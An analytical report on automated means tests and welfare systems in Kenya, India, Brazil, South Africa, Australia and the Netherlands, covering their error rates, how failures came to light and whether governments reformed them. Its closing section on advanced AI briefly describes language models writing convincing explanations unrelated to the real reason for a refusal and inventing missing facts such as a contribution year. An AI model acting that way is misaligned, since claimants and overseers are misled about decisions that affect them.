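| 10,000 shillings | 500 (5.0%) | 300 (3.0%) | 523 (5.2%) |
| 15,000 shillings | 500 (3.3%) | 413 (2.75%) | 784 (5.2%) |

Even with a large error, the first household pays much less than it did before. The minimum premium also reduces the effect of some of the model's errors, because any household with a predicted income below about 10,900 shillings pays 300. But an error of this size eliminates everything the other two households should have gained from the reform. They pay 5.2 percent of their income, slightly more than the 5 percent that SHA condemned. They could also opt out of the old scheme, but the new one is compulsory.

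SHA also says it protects households from overestimates by grouping them into bands and charging everyone in a band its lowest rate. The reconstruction did not include this adjustment, which would reduce some bills. How much it helps depends on how wide the bands are. If a band covered premiums from 501 to 850 shillings, a family with a predicted premium of 800 would pay 501, which would still be too much if it should have paid 300.

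The authority's main statistic is that it assesses 92 percent of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that 45 percent owe between 300 and 500 shillings, 47 percent owe between 501 and 850, and 7.5 percent owe more than 1,000. These totals don't show whether the right families are in each group, since a household that should pay 300 shillings but owes 800 still counts toward the 92 percent. More than half of informal households now owe more than the old flat fee, which is correct if their household income is above about 18,200 shillings.

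Some of the criticism also overstates the burden. A health volunteer in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most of her clients owe 650 shillings a month, which the article says is 10 percent or more of income for people below the poverty line. But the urban line, 7,193 shillings a month in 2021, is for one adult. For a couple at the line, 650 shillings would be about 4.5 percent of their joint income, and for a larger family it would be less. The premium would reach 10 percent only for people who live alone or are far below the line, although the volunteer's clients may well include many of both.

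Whether officials would judge poverty better is also uncertain. In 2020 and 2021, Kenyan counties asked health volunteers and village elders to list poor households for free insurance. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) found that local politicians had influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters, and that as a result the lists left out some poor households and included some that were not poor. It did not measure how common these errors were. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues found proxy means tests more accurate than community selection. But people interviewed for Maritim, Mbau and colleagues' *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* worried that SHA's test would exclude poor households and miss what local people understand by poverty.

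### Registered members and paying members

SHA's chief executive told members of parliament that it had registered 32.2 million people by the end of July 2026, but that only about 5 million were paying. Capital FM's *Only 1 in 6 SHA members actively contributing despite 32m registration* (2026) counts the other 27 million as not contributing. That exaggerates the problem, because many of them are children and other dependants who do not owe a premium of their own.

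Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026), citing an SHA report, puts registration at 30.1 million people on 31 March. Of these, 16.8 million were principal members, who are responsible for paying, and 4.78 million of the principal members, or about 28 percent, were active contributors. Non-payment is concentrated among informal workers. If all 4.2 million salaried members were paying, only about 580,000 of the 12.6 million informal members were, or less than 5 percent. The true figure is higher if some salaried members had lapsed. Radio Generation's *26 million Kenyans registered under SHA as authority reviews fraudulent claims* gives an earlier count of 890,000 informal contributors, which would be about 7 percent of the 12.6 million.

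The old fund had a larger share of active members, but Africa Check (2025) reports that they were still fewer than half in 2023, at 7.1 million of 16.2 million. Nation's *Employed Kenyans bear crushing SHA burden as millions dodge levy* reports that only 22 percent of the old fund's informal members were active, even though they were all charged the same flat fee and no model was involved. These percentages are not fully comparable with the new fund's, because registration is now compulsory and brings in people who would never have joined the old fund.

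At least part of the gap has causes other than the model. Informal members now have to pay for a year at once. Millicent Akinyi, a fish trader who had managed 500 shillings a month before, told Nation that she dropped out for this reason. Members of parliament pointed to irregular and seasonal incomes. According to health-sector representatives in Eastleigh Voice's *Only 1.4 million informal workers enrolled in SHIF, says Health CS Duale*, some people wait until they fall ill before paying. Letting people pay in instalments may not help much on its own, since Nation reports that a scheme for this had attracted only 1,207 people.

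SHA could measure how much the size of the premium affects whether families pay by comparing those just above and just below a boundary between premium bands. These families have almost the same predicted income but owe different amounts. If a much smaller share pays above the boundary, the higher premium is keeping people out. If the shares are the same, annual billing, distrust or poor service is more likely to blame. Neither SHA nor its critics appear to have published such a comparison.

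allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 SHA began a month of door-to-door visits to register people, correct their contribution records and arrange flexible payments. SHA could also use visits to a random sample of homes to record what families spend, which would give it some of the current data its consultants had asked for two years earlier.

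## How failures come to light

Kenya's health authority had a written warning about its formula days before it began charging people, but the public did not learn of the warning for another 19 months. In other countries, failures have taken even longer to surface, partly because refusing an eligible person leaves much less evidence than paying someone ineligible.

### Why exclusion is hard to see

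A wrongful payment leaves a name, an amount and a date in the accounts. Auditors can sample payments and visit the recipients, as they did with Telangana's pensions. The agency has no similar list of people it should have paid but didn't. A rejected applicant may have a file, but a family turned away from a ration shop may leave only a failed scan, and a widow who never applied because her neighbours said it was hopeless leaves no record.

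People who are refused often can't find out why. Masood, the activist who took Telangana to court, told the Pulitzer Center that they used to get answers from local officials, but "now the officials just don't know". Officials in several Indian states told a journalist from The Reporters' Collective that they followed the software because "people lie and hide their wealth", and officials who believe this will probably assume that complaints are lies too.

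Complaining also takes time and money. In the village of Chhichhrana in Haryana, at least six families lost pensions because of database errors, including one that recorded an income of 600,000 rupees a year for a nine-year-old girl. The families made repeated trips to district offices with sworn statements, and still went six months without their pensions.

If an agency counts only the mistakes that people succeed in correcting, its figures will look better than its performance:

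recorded error rate = true error rate × share of wrongly removed people who complain × share of those complaints that succeed

Suppose an agency removes 10,000 people from a welfare list and 2,000 of them were eligible. If 30 percent of the 2,000 complain and half of those succeed, the agency records 300 mistakes, an error rate of 3 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. If it moves the appeals office farther away and only 15 percent complain, the recorded rate falls to 1.5 percent. In both cases, the agency also records a saving on everyone who stays off the list, including at least 1,700 eligible people.

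The true rate of wrongful removals can be very high. According to The Reporters' Collective, Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through Family ID, or 70 percent, were eligible. Before anyone checked, the state could have counted all 63,353 removals as prevented fraud.

Kenya's president, William Ruto, has also used registration figures in a flattering way. On 18 November 2026 he told parliament that 33.7 million people had registered with SHA, compared with about 8 million under the old fund in 2022. Africa Check, in a guide republished by allAfrica, found that the old fund had about 15.5 million principal members and 14.5 million dependants in June 2022. On those figures, registration grew by about 3.7 million rather than the 25.7 million Ruto's comparison implies, although the two schemes count people somewhat differently. The new total comes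 from a dashboard that the public cannot see.

SHA says anyone who disputes a premium can get a prompt review. It has also promised simpler appeals and shorter review times, according to Bosire in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. If it keeps that promise, its recorded errors should rise at first, and critics could easily take the rise as a sign that the model has become worse.

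### What each route can find

Complaints work fastest when many people lose something at once, especially if some of them have influence. Jharkhand suspended its cuts to the grain supply within four months, after customers and ration dealers protested. The fingerprint checks caused harm more gradually, and dealers had less reason to object to them. Khalid's *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand* found that a significant share of cardholders in Ranchi district still could not buy their grain a year after the checks became compulsory.

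Household surveys can find people who never complained, because researchers choose whom to visit. They also help when a government's own numbers are unreliable. Scroll.in's *Jharkhand* reports that the state revised its count of cancelled ration cards from 1.1 million to 696,000. But good surveys are slow. Muralidharan and colleagues published their Jharkhand results in February 2020, more than two years after the first supply cuts ended, and by then the state was reportedly preparing another mass cancellation.

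Auditors, unlike researchers, can demand an agency's records, including its refusals. Brazil's comptroller general (CGU) identified reasons for refusal that had suddenly become more common, then examined the rules behind them. It also filled in trial applications to see what claimants would see. These methods let it find badly designed rules without waiting for complaints. But its 2023 audit left out rural benefits, survivors' pensions and payments to prisoners' families, because the social security institute (INSS) had only recently automated them. INSS's own auditors later examined survivors' pension claims from the first half of 2025 and found serious faults in the form.

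A few complaints can lead a court to order a much larger review. Masood's petition described around ten wrongful exclusions, and the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to re-check 1.9 million cancelled cards. The court could hear the case only because an organisation found the excluded families and paid for a lawyer.

Deaths attract the most attention but are poor evidence of how often a system fails. Scroll.in cites estimates of 23 reported deaths in Jharkhand between 2015 and 2019 from starvation and lack of subsidised grain. The causes are hard to establish afterwards, and in one case the state ordered officials to exhume a 65-year-old man's body for an autopsy. But after Santoshi Kumari's death made national news, The Wire reports, the food minister confirmed that the state had cancelled her family's ration card, an admission the family could hardly have obtained alone.

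### How reporters obtained Kenya's formula

The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) reports that Kenya's government published the formula in the official gazette in March 2024, before the launch, but described the inputs only as "household-specific and individual-specific indicators". Brian Lishenga, chair of an association of private hospitals, said the formula "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian".

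In August 2025 Africa Uncensored used the Access to Information Act to ask SHA for the exact formula, the variables and their weights. According to Lighthouse Reports, SHA refused to acknowledge the request. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, who were reporting the story, then complained to Kenya's ombudsman, the Commission on Administrative Justice. The commission enforces the constitutional right to information, as it explains in its ruling in another case, *Saddam Amatonyo versus Social Health Authority* (2026). The commission ordered SHA to respond.

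In November 2025 SHA sent a ten-page document that identified the household survey behind the model, gave the regression formula and listed the 43 variables, but left out the weights.

The reporters could estimate the missing weights themselves, because an ordinary regression normally has only one best set of weights for a given survey and list of variables. The reporters got most of the survey from the national statistics bureau's catalogue and asked the bureau for some data on what households owned that was missing from it. They then matched SHA's variables to the survey questions, calculating a few, such as the proportion of working-age men and women in a household. Their model explained about as much of the variation in consumption as one in a paper co-written by an early designer of the system, which suggests that the reconstruction was close.

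The reporters published their results on 4 May 2026, nine months after the request. They had also obtained the consultants' warning, which SHA had not included in its answer. People can request only the information they know to ask for, and few outside the government would have known that the consultants' report existed.

Telangana's information technology department told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that it could not release the source code or data formats of Samagra Vedika because the vendor had "rights over" them. After several requests and appeals, a senior official agreed to demonstrate the system to the journalist from The Reporters' Collective. Three officials instead showed her slides at high speed and did not let her record them or take a copy. Even the full code might not have been enough, because she would have needed the state's databases to find out how often the system matched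 the wrong people.

Kenya's ombudsman has since issued another order against SHA. allAfrica reported in July 2026 that the agency had 21 days to release detailed records of its payments to hospitals. SHA needs such records for its accounts, but nobody has compiled a list of people who stayed away from hospital because they could not afford the premium, so it would be much harder to order the release of that information.

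### How long it took

The table compares four systems. A warning counts as internal if it came from government auditors, staff or hired consultants.

| System | Launch | First known internal warning | First public measurement | Route | Delay after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint checks, Jharkhand | August 2016 | None known | December 2017 | Researchers' household survey | 16 months |
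| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | 2016 | None known | July 2022 | Court-ordered re-check | 67–78 months |
| Automatic decisions, Brazil | September 2017 | October 2020 | October 2023 | Federal audit | 73 months |
| Insurance premiums, Kenya | October 2024 | September 2024 | May 2026 | Information request by journalists | 19 months |

The measurements differ. Telangana's re-check counted families who qualified, whatever the reason for the cancellation. Brazil's 2023 audit counted suspicious refusals. The audit court later estimated how many refusals were wrong, using decisions from as late as May 2024, at least 80 months after launch. In Kenya, a 2025 paper had tested a similar model, but the journalists were the first outside the government to test SHA's disclosed formula.

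In all four cases, either someone outside the agency made the first measurement or a court ordered it. Outsiders worked fairly quickly when they had what they needed. In Jharkhand, Drèze and colleagues surveyed households in June 2017 and published six months later. The Kenyan reporters also needed about six months once they had SHA's answer. Most of the delay came earlier, while the systems were already affecting large numbers of people.

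The two shorter delays were in places where outsiders could get the important data without the agency's databases. Researchers in Jharkhand could visit families, and Kenya's statistics bureau had a usable survey. In Telangana and Brazil, much of the evidence was in government files, and the first measurement took about six years. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an independent household survey can expose problems sooner than an agency's own reporting.

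Even when the delay is long, the government may have known about the problem. Kenya's consultants warned the government before the launch, and The Elephant's sources say the World Bank and the International Labour Organization also raised concerns. One source said some in the health ministry resisted, but pressure to go ahead came from "a very high place". The sources are anonymous, but the consultants' written report supports the main point.

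### Countries where failures stay hidden

These four cases come from three countries with active journalists, audit bodies, courts and laws on access to information. Known failures come disproportionately from such countries because people there have more ways to discover and publicize them. Egypt and Rwanda also use proxy means tests, according to Lighthouse Reports, but none of the well-documented failures discussed here comes from either country. That could mean the tests work well there, or that fewer people can safely and successfully investigate them.

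In Jordan, a less open country, an algorithm determines who receives cash transfers. Human Rights Watch published a critical report on it in 2023, based partly on interviews with families who had applied. Such interviews can show that a score misjudged particular families and how, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would take a representative survey of incomes, along with either the official scores or enough of the formula to reproduce them. Failures would be even harder to detect in a country where people fear losing their benefits if they talk, because the individual stories might never come out either.

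Togo's government allowed a failure rate to become public without pressure from a court or a newspaper. The researchers who developed the country's phone-based method measured its errors and published them. But a government that invites researchers to help design a programme is probably more careful than most, so Togo's results may not be typical of countries with weak oversight.

A lack of scandals is stronger evidence that a system is harmless in countries where harmful systems are more likely to be exposed. Suppose that in both an open country and a closed one, 50 of every 100 such systems seriously harm eligible people. If investigators in the open country expose 80 percent of the harmful systems within five years, 60 systems will have had no scandal, and 10 of those (17 percent) will be harmful. If investigators in the closed country expose only 10 percent, 95 systems will have had no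 scandal, and 45 of those (47 percent) will be harmful.

Selection can also make automation look worse than it is. Journalists and activists tend to investigate systems that people complain about, so the proportion of famous cases that went badly is a poor guide to the proportion of all systems that do. The table probably understates the typical delay, because it covers only failures that have surfaced and leaves out systems whose mistakes are still hidden.

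For a country without audits, a forecaster can start with the error rates measured for the same technique elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for Australia's aid agency in which proxy means tests missed between 44 and 71 percent of poor households in four countries. These rates depend heavily on how many households a programme covers, so they need adjusting for each case. But they are a better starting point for judging an unaudited poverty score than the number of complaints the agency acknowledges.

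## Whether reforms follow

A government that learns its software has harmed people can withdraw the system, pause it and bring it back, repair it, keep it unchanged, or extend it to more people or decisions. The table sorts 16 systems by what their governments did.

| Outcome | System | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Robodebt, Australia | The government stopped raising debts this way in 2019 and later refunded them |
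| Withdrawn | Childcare benefit recoveries, Netherlands | The tax authority ended its all-or-nothing recoveries and began compensating parents |
| Paused and brought back | Student funding score, Kenya | The High Court prohibited it in December 2024, and the Court of Appeal let it resume in March 2025 |
| Paused and brought back | Cuts to ration supplies, Jharkhand | The state suspended them within four months and resumed them in August 2018 |
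| Paused and brought back | Identity rule for cooking gas, India | The government dropped it in early 2014 and relaunched it that November |
| Paused and brought back | Traffic cameras, Metro Manila | The Supreme Court suspended them in 2022, and the regional authority resumed in 2025 |
| Paused and brought back | Instant traffic fines, Kenya | A judge suspended them in March 2026, and a new version began in June |
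| Repaired | Listahanan, Philippines | The second list used a better formula, and a new register is replacing it |
| Kept unchanged | Smartcards, Andhra Pradesh | Leaders nearly scrapped them in 2013 but continued after seeing the trial's results |
| Kept unchanged | Family ID, Haryana | The chief minister admitted to 44,050 wrongful removals, but the state kept the system |
| Kept unchanged | Health premium score, Kenya | The health authority defended it in May 2026 |
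| Kept unchanged | Income checks for an emergency grant, South Africa | The High Court ruled against them in January 2025, and the government sought to appeal |
| Extended | Samagra Vedika, Telangana | The state used it to screen new ration cards while the court case continued |
| Extended | Identity checks for rations, India | By 2025 the government was re-verifying all 800 million beneficiaries |
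| Extended | Attendance app for public works, India | A 2025 law made digital attendance compulsory |
| Extended | Automatic benefit decisions, Brazil | Software's share of decisions doubled from 2022 to 2023, though the audit court has ordered a partial repair |

Some of these systems could go in more than one row. Manila's cameras, for instance, went back into use and later came under a new traffic code with boards to hear objections. The table leaves out Togo's emergency payments and the tax experiments in Senegal and India, which were temporary programmes or trials. It also leaves out Andhra Pradesh's village volunteers, because people rather than software stopped payments there. It is unclear what Jordan changed after Human Rights Watch criticised its poverty score.

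Of the governments on the list, only Australia and the Netherlands have withdrawn a system for good. Of the others, Kenya has come closest, with the score it uses to decide how much help each student gets.

### Kenya's student funding score

Under Kenya's old rules, the government was supposed to pay 80 percent of a standard cost for each university student. Families paid the rest, often with a loan from the Higher Education Loans Board (HELB). President William Ruto launched a replacement in May 2023. The Star's *Why the current needs-based university funding model fell short* (2026) explains that a means test now places each student in a band based on household income, family background and social circumstances. Scholarships and loans together cover 60 to 95 percent of the cost of a course, and the family pays the rest.

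Being placed in the wrong band can be very expensive for a family. If a medical course costs 612,000 shillings, a family in the neediest band pays 30,600 and a family in the least needy band pays 244,800.

Students at several universities soon complained that the test had classified poor families as financially stable, and some held demonstrations. Emmanuel Manyasa, an education researcher, told The Star that the government had not properly checked whether the test worked before using it. Another education specialist blamed applicants who lied on the forms. The complaints show that the test misjudged some students, but not how many, or whether the errors came from the formula or from applicants' answers.

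The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a student group and others sued in October 2023. Justice Chacha Mwita ruled for them on 20 December 2024 and prohibited the model until the government complied with the law. The judgment, Kenya Law's *Kenya Human Rights Commission & 3 others v Attorney General* (2024), gives several grounds:

- The Universities Act still prescribed the old model, and parliament had not changed it.
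- The government had not consulted the public. Ruto had launched the model five weeks before the date on the report that recommended it.
- The test counted a private school as a sign of wealth, although many parents make sacrifices to pay the fees.
- The rules classed a family earning 70,000 to 200,000 shillings a month as "less needy" without saying whether this was before or after tax, and they did not define a household.
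- Nobody knew who would hear appeals or how.
- The first students affected had chosen their courses under the old rules.

This ruling went much further than the Indian order on Telangana's ration cards, which did not mention the software. But Justice Mwita also held that sorting students by their families' finances was itself discriminatory, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate test. The ruling therefore gave the government a strong reason to pass a law and much less reason to improve its predictions.

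The prohibition lasted three months. In January 2025 the agency that places students in universities asked the High Court to suspend the judgment while the government made the model lawful, according to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2025). On 26 March the Court of Appeal suspended the judgment until it could hear the government's appeal. Nation's *Court clears contentious Ruto university funding model* reports that both sides had agreed to this on two main conditions. The government had 14 days to tell students how they could challenge their classification, and it had to warn them that their funding might change.

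Five days later Ruto said the court had found the model lawful. The Elimu Bora Working Group, one of the groups that had sued, pointed out that the judges had not ruled on whether it was lawful, and they do not appear to have done so since.

Meanwhile, the government kept changing the test. According to The Standard, Ruto had redesigned the model four times by about mid-2025. His advisers proposed three categories of need. The government launched the model with four, then moved to five bands, and finally planned to score each student from 1 to 100.

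The finer scale fixes a flaw in the bands, which could give a student with 79 points far less than one with 80. But it does not help a student who should have 80 points and gets 40. The government also cut fees at about the same time, including those for studying medicine, which fell from 612,000 shillings to 450,000. A family wrongly asked for 40 percent would then owe 180,000 shillings instead of 244,800, so the fee cut probably helped misclassified students more than the new scale did. The Star was still describing bands in July 2026, so it is unclear how fully the scale replaced them.

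### What Ruto abandoned in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, Ruto announced that every student with a college or university place would get full funding, whatever their family earned. He also said, "We tried the differentiated model. It didn't work". In the speech as allAfrica quoted it, he seems to have meant the older model, because he complained that its funding had fallen from a promised 80 percent to 40. A report carried by allAfrica nevertheless treated the remark as an admission that means testing had failed. He criticised the means-tested model more mildly, calling it "not good enough" because some students who qualified for medicine or engineering could not afford the family contribution. A week later, allAfrica quoted him claiming "very good progress" with it.

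Other officials soon qualified the promise. David Ndii, who chairs Ruto's council of economic advisers, wrote that the president had said students would be "fully funded", not that the government would fund them. The education minister, Julius Ogamba, said that support would still depend on need and that the government would strengthen means testing, according to Education News' *CS Ogamba explains Ruto’s new university funding model*. Ruto had told MPs that the final version was already before them, but Nation reported in *Varsity fees reality check for Ruto* that it could find no such bill in parliament.

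A bill did appear in August. allAfrica reports that it would merge HELB and two other funding bodies into one authority. Accounts of how students would be funded conflict:

- Chebet (2026), in *Gov't proposes scrapping of university scholarships, replace them with loans*, reports that every student would get a loan for the full amount and nobody would get a scholarship.
- Education News' *New funding Bill proposes wider student financing, priority for public universities* reports that scholarships would remain but loans would be larger.
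- Nyaundi, in *Inside Ruto's university funding grand plan*, reports that scholarships would go only to top performers and students from poor families.

If Nyaundi is right, someone will still have to decide which families are poor, and the means test could survive in a smaller role. Ogamba also said all university students would move to loans once the bill passed, according to The Standard's *All university students to shift to new loan-based funding model*.

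The National Assembly was inviting public comments in September (Capital FM, *National Assembly invites public views on six Education Reform Bills*, 2026). The bill had apparently not passed by mid-November, when Ruto was still urging MPs to hurry (Kihaki, *Ruto challenge MPs to fast-track Tertiary Education Funding Bill*). The old model remains in force until they pass it.

Loans would at least reduce the need for predictions, because the government could collect up to 25 percent of what a graduate actually earns instead of estimating what a student's parents earn. This should work well for graduates with formal jobs, whose employers can deduct the money. Graduates in informal work would have to agree on a repayment plan with the new authority, which would have the same trouble finding out what they earn.

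### Why the health premium survived

Two days after Ruto's announcement, Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to reconsider the SHA health insurance scheme as well. The government kept the scheme, including the formula that sets informal workers' premiums. Both systems predict income from limited information, and both have charged poor families too much, so something else must explain the difference in outcome.

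Students were better organised than informal workers. They share campuses, learn their classifications at about the same time and can march together. A student group also helped bring the lawsuit. Informal workers are scattered across the country, and most of those registered with SHA do not pay, which is easier than protesting. But students began demonstrating soon after the 2023 launch, and Ruto did not promise to replace the model until three years later.

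The universities' finances may have mattered more. The Standard's *Universities need funds urgently, not another policy reset* (2026) puts the shortfall in scholarship money at about 38.7 billion shillings over three years. Nation reports that HELB received 56.71 billion shillings for 2026, just under half of what it needed for 1.2 million students. Even with a perfect means test, the board would have to give half the students nothing or give everyone half of what they need. Manyasa also argues that no allocation method will work without enough money. The shortage was a good reason to change the funding, but not to blame the score. Kenya's hospitals were also waiting for the government to pay old insurance claims, so money owed to institutions cannot by itself explain the difference.

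Court rulings do not explain it well either. In July 2024 the High Court also found the law behind the health scheme unconstitutional, but the Court of Appeal suspended that ruling before the scheme launched. The health authority did have one legal advantage, an act of parliament requiring informal households to pay according to their means. The student model had no such law, so the government had to go to parliament whether it wanted to save or replace the model.

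The cost of reversal is a more promising explanation, though lost premiums would be a small part of it. If about 580,000 informal members pay an average of 600 shillings a month, the government collects roughly 4 billion shillings a year from them. Providing care to all 12.6 million informal members, most of whom do not pay now, would cost more. The government can promise students full funding and later recover much of the money from graduates, but it can't easily lend a fish trader the cost of an operation and expect repayment.

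Kenya will hold a general election in August 2027, and Faith Odhiambo, a former head of its law society, warned against using free rights as "campaign bait". The election gives Ruto a reason to promise popular changes to both schemes, so it explains the timing of the student announcement better than the choice of scheme. The ability to shift costs to graduates seems to fit the contrast between the schemes best, but two schemes are too few to test this explanation against the alternatives.

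### South Africa's emergency grant

South Africa's courts examined an automated income check in more detail. In 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with almost no income. It paid 350 rand a month, later raised to 370 (about $20). People applied online. The social security agency, SASSA, compared their details with government databases every month and checked whether more than 624 rand had come into their bank accounts.

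Money paid into an account is not always income. If a woman's sister sends her 700 rand to buy school shoes for a nephew, the bank check can make her income look too high for the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules in court.

On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala, of the High Court in Pretoria, found much of the process unconstitutional. He objected to online-only applications, the bank and database checks, a definition of income broad enough to include occasional gifts, and a rule that barred new evidence on appeal. These criticisms match the causes of wrongful refusals much more closely than Kenya's ruling did, because an agency that complied would have to judge income differently and consider new evidence from people it had refused.

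The government applied for leave to appeal. In South Africa, such an application normally suspends a court order automatically, so the strongest ruling on the list did not immediately help anyone. In the Kenyan case, students at least got an appeals process in exchange for the suspension. Delay also saves the government money. If the checks wrongly excluded a hypothetical one million people, each month of litigation would save 370 million rand.

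### Whether richer states avoid failure

Australia and the Netherlands have good records, well-trained officials and plenty of money, but both made similar mistakes on a very large scale.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months, the software would attribute 1,000 dollars to every fortnight, including those spent on benefits, and calculate that they had been overpaid. They would have to produce old payslips to avoid a debt. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and automation raised this to about 20,000 a week.

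The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. It ended after the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not prove a debt. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law.

The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small mistakes, such as failing to pay their full share of the costs. It used a risk model to help choose whom to check, and one of the model's factors was whether a person had Dutch nationality. One of the authority's legal advisers warned in 2017 that parents deserved compensation. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years, until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

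High state capacity did not prevent either failure. As in Kenya, each government had a written warning and either went ahead or carried on. But two scandals are too few to show how often automated systems fail in rich countries, which may avoid many other failures without publicity.

Capacity did help with compensation. Australia had a record of each debt and payment, and it refunded about 750 million dollars. The Netherlands promised wrongly treated parents at least 30,000 euros each but moved much more slowly, because officials had to reconstruct individual cases. Many parents waited years for a decision.

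Both countries also had an easier task because they were returning money they had collected. Telangana would have had to find families who had lost their cards years earlier, decide which of them had qualified and value the rice they had not received. A fairer test of capacity would compare a wrongful debt in Australia with one in a poorer country, but none of the other benefit systems in the table allows that comparison.

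### Conditions for correction

A full correction compensates the people already harmed and stops the mistake from happening again. Australia did both when it ended Robodebt. The Netherlands stopped the mistake and is still compensating people. Haryana admitted thousands of mistakes but kept the system that had made them. Kenya's changes to its student score might prevent some future errors but did not repay families already overcharged.

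Australia's government issued refunds after conceding that the method itself was unlawful, and it had a list of victims and enough money to pay them. Where courts objected mainly to procedure, governments fixed the procedure and kept using the systems. Manila's cameras now operate under a new code, and Kenya may soon have a law for student funding. These changes are improvements because a motorist with a hearing or a student with a right of appeal can contest a mistake, but the software may make as many mistakes as before.

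Systems were also more likely to stop, at least for a while, when they harmed people with influence. The systems that harmed Jharkhand's ration dealers, Kenyan students and motorists in two countries were all paused. By contrast, of the five systems that judge whether poor people in India, Brazil, South Africa and the Philippines qualify for help, all but Listahanan are in the "kept" or "extended" rows.

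The table is weak evidence for any general rule. It favours systems that attracted complaints and probably misses any that a ministry quietly dropped after a month. Fourteen of the 16 systems come from five countries, and half of those are Indian. Some outcomes are also very recent. If Kenya's parliament passes a bill that ends means testing, the number of withdrawals outside the two rich countries will rise from zero to one.

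Even if those 14 systems were a random sample, finding no withdrawals among them would not prove that withdrawals are very rare. If the true rate were 19 percent, a sample of 14 would still contain none about one time in 20 (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). A forecaster could reasonably expect most such systems to survive exposure, but should not rule out withdrawal.

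## What advanced AI changes

Many past mistakes happened because software could not use evidence that a person would have understood. Brazil's benefit software, for example, registered that an applicant had attached a document but did not read its contents, a task that language models can do. Reading documents would not have prevented other failures, such as Jharkhand holding ration dealers responsible for grain they no longer had, or Australia using an unlawful method to calculate debts.

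The Brazilian auditors' sample gives a rough idea of how much AI could help by reading applications. A model that compared applicants' answers with their documents and the government's records could have flagged 110 of the 261 automatic refusals for review, although some of those applications would still have been refused.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a widow claims a pension that requires fifteen years of contributions, but the register shows only fourteen. Her only proof of the missing year is a handwritten letter from an employer that has since closed, and she speaks a regional language better than the official one.

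| Step | Older software | What a language model or agent can add | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A fixed form in the official language | Questions in her own language, with follow-ups | She has no phone or signal |
| Evidence | A note that she attached a file | A reading of the letter, linked to the missing year | Nobody has the authority to correct the register |
| Decision | Refusal, because fourteen is less than fifteen | A warning that the letter and the register disagree | The agency has a savings target |
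| Notice | A standard sentence | The year that is missing and what would prove it | The agency withholds its reasons |
| Appeal | A blank form | Help with writing the appeal and finding evidence | Nobody can reverse the decision |
| Monitoring | A count of decisions | A search of complaints and refusals for patterns | The government ignores the results |

A spoken conversation could help people who can't read and could clear up questions as badly worded as the one about "B60" in Brazil. But it needs working equipment. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in Rwanda that tested whether language models could make referral decisions from recordings of medical consultations. Nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete. In the bank's survey of governments, the main barriers to using AI with the public included weak support for local languages,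 poor connections and a lack of skills.

Models have also made old paper records much cheaper to use. The World Bank cites a study in which generative AI digitised large tables at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing. The share of tables with structural errors fell from 61.4 percent to 0.35 percent, though a correctly structured table can still contain wrong numbers.

A model that accurately copies an outdated record still produces outdated information. When Albert and colleagues checked the Philippine poverty register in 2024, the recorded marital status of the household head matched what they found in only 38 percent of cases. One family had moved to another region and grown from six people to nine, and its head had gone from farm work to unemployment. A model could collect updated details from the family, but they would help only if the welfare department accepted them and updated the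 register.

A model might also apply the rules more strictly than an official would. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports the same result for other leading models. A pension office that used such models might do fewer favours for friends, but it might also refuse a widow whom a kind official would have helped.

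The government would still decide how strict to be. With older matching software, it could raise or lower a threshold. With a language model, it could add an instruction such as "treat handwritten evidence as insufficient", which would affect every claimant with a handwritten letter. Officials might never see that instruction. The developers of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for judges in Pakistan, gave it standing instructions that the judges could not view or change, although these were harmless.

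A notice that names the missing year would be clearly better than a standard sentence. But a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with why the agency refused the claim. An agency could reduce this risk by using ordinary code to apply the fifteen-year rule and the model only to explain the result.

If AI helps people appeal, it could create a new backlog. Brazil's social security institute, INSS, would receive about 45,000 more appeals a month if people appealed twice the share of refusals that they did in 2022 and INSS kept refusing claims at its early 2026 rate. INSS might then automate appeals as well. A well-written appeal would also achieve little under a rule that barred new evidence, like the one South Africa's High Court criticised.

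A willing government may gain the most from using advanced AI for monitoring. Brazil's auditors found faulty rules by looking for refusal reasons that had suddenly become common, and a model could run that search every day. It could also phone a random sample of people whose claims had failed, as callers in Telangana phoned farmers. That would reach some people who never complain, though not those without phones.

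### New ways to fail

A model may repeat the same mistake in every similar case, while different officials make different ones. Suppose each official wrongly refuses 10 percent of valid claims and the mistakes are independent. Only 1 percent of valid claims would then fail both a first decision and a review. If a single model with the same error rate handled both steps and repeated its mistakes, 10 percent would fail both. Among a million valid claims, that is 100,000 wrongful refusals instead of 10,000. However, an agency that finds a repeated mistake can correct every affected case at once.

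Models also guess when they lack information. The course for judges using JudgeGPT, for example, included a warning about invented citations. An agency that chose a model only for its general ability could get one that fills in a missing contribution year instead of prompting the user for it.

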